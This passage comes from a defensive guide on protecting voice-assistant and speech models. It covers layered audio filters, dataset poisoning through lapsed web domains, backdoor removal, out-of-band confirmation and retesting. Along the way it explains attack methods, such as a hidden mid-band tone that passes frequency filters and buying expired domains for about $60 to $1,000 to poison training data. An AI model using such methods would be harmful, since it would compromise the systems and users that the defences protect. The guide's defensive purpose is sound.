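With m = 10%, that is 1% for a correlation of 0, 5.5% for 0.5, and 10% for 1, where the second filter adds no protection.

Frequency filters are probably near the bad end of that range. A band-pass filter from 300 to 5,000 Hz and conversion to 8,000 samples per second both remove high tones, but both keep a sound hidden among the speech at 2,000 Hz. If 90% of the test attacks were high tones, each filter might stop 90% of the attacks, and the two together would still stop 90%. That figure also depends on the tester's mix of attacks, and a real attacker can use the 2,000 Hz sound every time.

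The tester should therefore run both layers on the same attacks, count the attacks that pass both, and then build an attack against the combination. Nasr and colleagues got past language-model detectors even when several protected the same system. One image defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied uses three models with different numerical precision, which vote on the answer. A simple attack on the average of the models' outputs reduced accuracy to 1.5%, and the researchers concluded that combinations of weak defences still appear weak.

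Combining detectors increases false alarms more reliably than it increases protection. If a service receives 10 million ordinary commands a day and acts on an alarm from either of two detectors, each with a 0.5% false-alarm rate, it will wrongly flag up to 100,000 of those commands.

### Measures that fail for other reasons

An added layer is most useful if it doesn't depend on the same assumption as the filter. For example, controlling the sources of training data works whatever frequency a trigger uses. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partners, describes datasets that consist of links to files on other people's websites. When a website's registration lapses, an attacker can buy the address and replace the files. Buying enough addresses to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60.

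The agencies recommend that whoever compiles the dataset publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a checksum that is extremely hard to forge. Developers should then discard any download that doesn't match its hash, keep the data in a signed database that records every change, and abort training if the database's certificate fails a check. Hashing takes little effort, but keeping records and vetting suppliers takes staff time and may rule out cheap data. A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, so a recording that a contributor poisoned before uploading it will still match.

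The agencies call filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and don't prescribe a method. Their suggestion to add clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples is doubtful for backdoors, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples a simple backdoor needs hardly changes as the clean data grows.

Fine-tuning on clean recordings can remove a backdoor without anyone finding the trigger, but it does not protect against adversarial examples. This worked on Whisper but not reliably on Qwen2.5-Omni. Geiping and colleagues note that repairing a pruned model this way works only with large quantities of trustworthy data. The developer has to pay for those recordings and the computing, then measure benign accuracy again. The recordings must also come from a different source, or they may contain the same poison.

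Asking the owner to confirm a risky action works against both backdoors and adversarial examples, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker produced the command. The confirmation should use a separate channel, such as a button on the owner's phone, since an attacker who can play a command can also play the word "yes". Confirming adds a few seconds to every genuine request, and owners who see too many prompts may start approving them without reading. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which sets out a test protocol for software agents, treats the frequency of approval prompts as a measure of lost usability. The protocol also allows attackers to try to persuade the user to approve, and anyone approving a voice system for use should include that in the test.

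### When to test again

The NSA and its partners advise cleaning the data before every training or fine-tuning run, and validating the model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it. A frequency limit also needs retesting after an attack on a similar defence is published, or when the microphone, audio format or sampling rate changes, because such a change can alter what reaches the filter.

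The agencies suggest that a slow decline in performance usually means the inputs have drifted from the training data, while an abrupt change is a sign of an attack. This is a reasonable way to detect attacks that lower ordinary accuracy, but not backdoors, which barely affect it.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that companies often update the models they host without announcing it, so earlier test results may no longer apply. To detect such updates, a developer who rents a speech recogniser can send it the same few hundred ordinary and attacked recordings every day. If many transcripts suddenly change, the defence is probably protecting a different model from the one it was tested on.

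A new use can justify a retest even if the model and filter stay the same. If an assistant that only played music starts making payments, attackers have a reason to spend far more time and computing power on it than the original tester did.
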